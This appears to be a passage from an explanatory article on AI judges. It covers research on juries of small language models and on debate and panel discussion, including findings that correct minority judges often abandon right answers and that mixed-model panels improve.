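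AI judges are especially likely to make the same mistakes as one another. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible jury of three from a pool of five small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. When models debated before judging, the results were slightly worse than those of the strongest model alone.

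### Correct minorities that give way

Debate also gave mixed results when Carro and colleagues used single AI judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also told AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief, to imitate people with prior opinions. Claude Sonnet 4 then tended to move further towards the belief it had been given. This resembles how people in the death-penalty experiment reacted to mixed evidence, but the model may simply have been following its instructions. Copies with a false belief fell from 13% accuracy to 8% after a debate, while similar copies rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Other models did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 4% to 20%.

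Carro and colleagues then put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs on the same panel and had them discuss the debate. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8% of the time. Minority judges were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. Those given the true belief abandoned the correct answer 26% of the time, while those given the false belief switched to it 18% of the time. In seven-judge panels, these last two rates were 17% and 9%.

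The correct minorities gave way even though, in the three-judge panels, they reported slightly more confidence than the mistaken minorities did. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that the copies may have held on to false beliefs more firmly even though the instructions had the same form. It could also be chance, since the difference in how often the two kinds of minority gave way in three-judge panels was not significant once the researchers took confidence into account (p = 0.22). Their experiments have no comparable result for people.

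Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, mostly because panels that started with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer during discussion. A developer who asks for a unanimous verdict may think the judges have checked each other's reasoning when some have only stopped objecting.

The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models. Mistaken minorities then adopted the correct answer more often than correct minorities abandoned it (28% versus 11% in seven-judge panels), and discussion raised the accuracy of those panels from 58% to 64%. The judges also had different demographic descriptions in their prompts, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone. Until researchers separate the two effects, it is safer to record every judge's verdict before discussion and keep the dissenting ones. The developer can then still see an error that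 only one judge found, even if the rest of the panel outvoted that judge.
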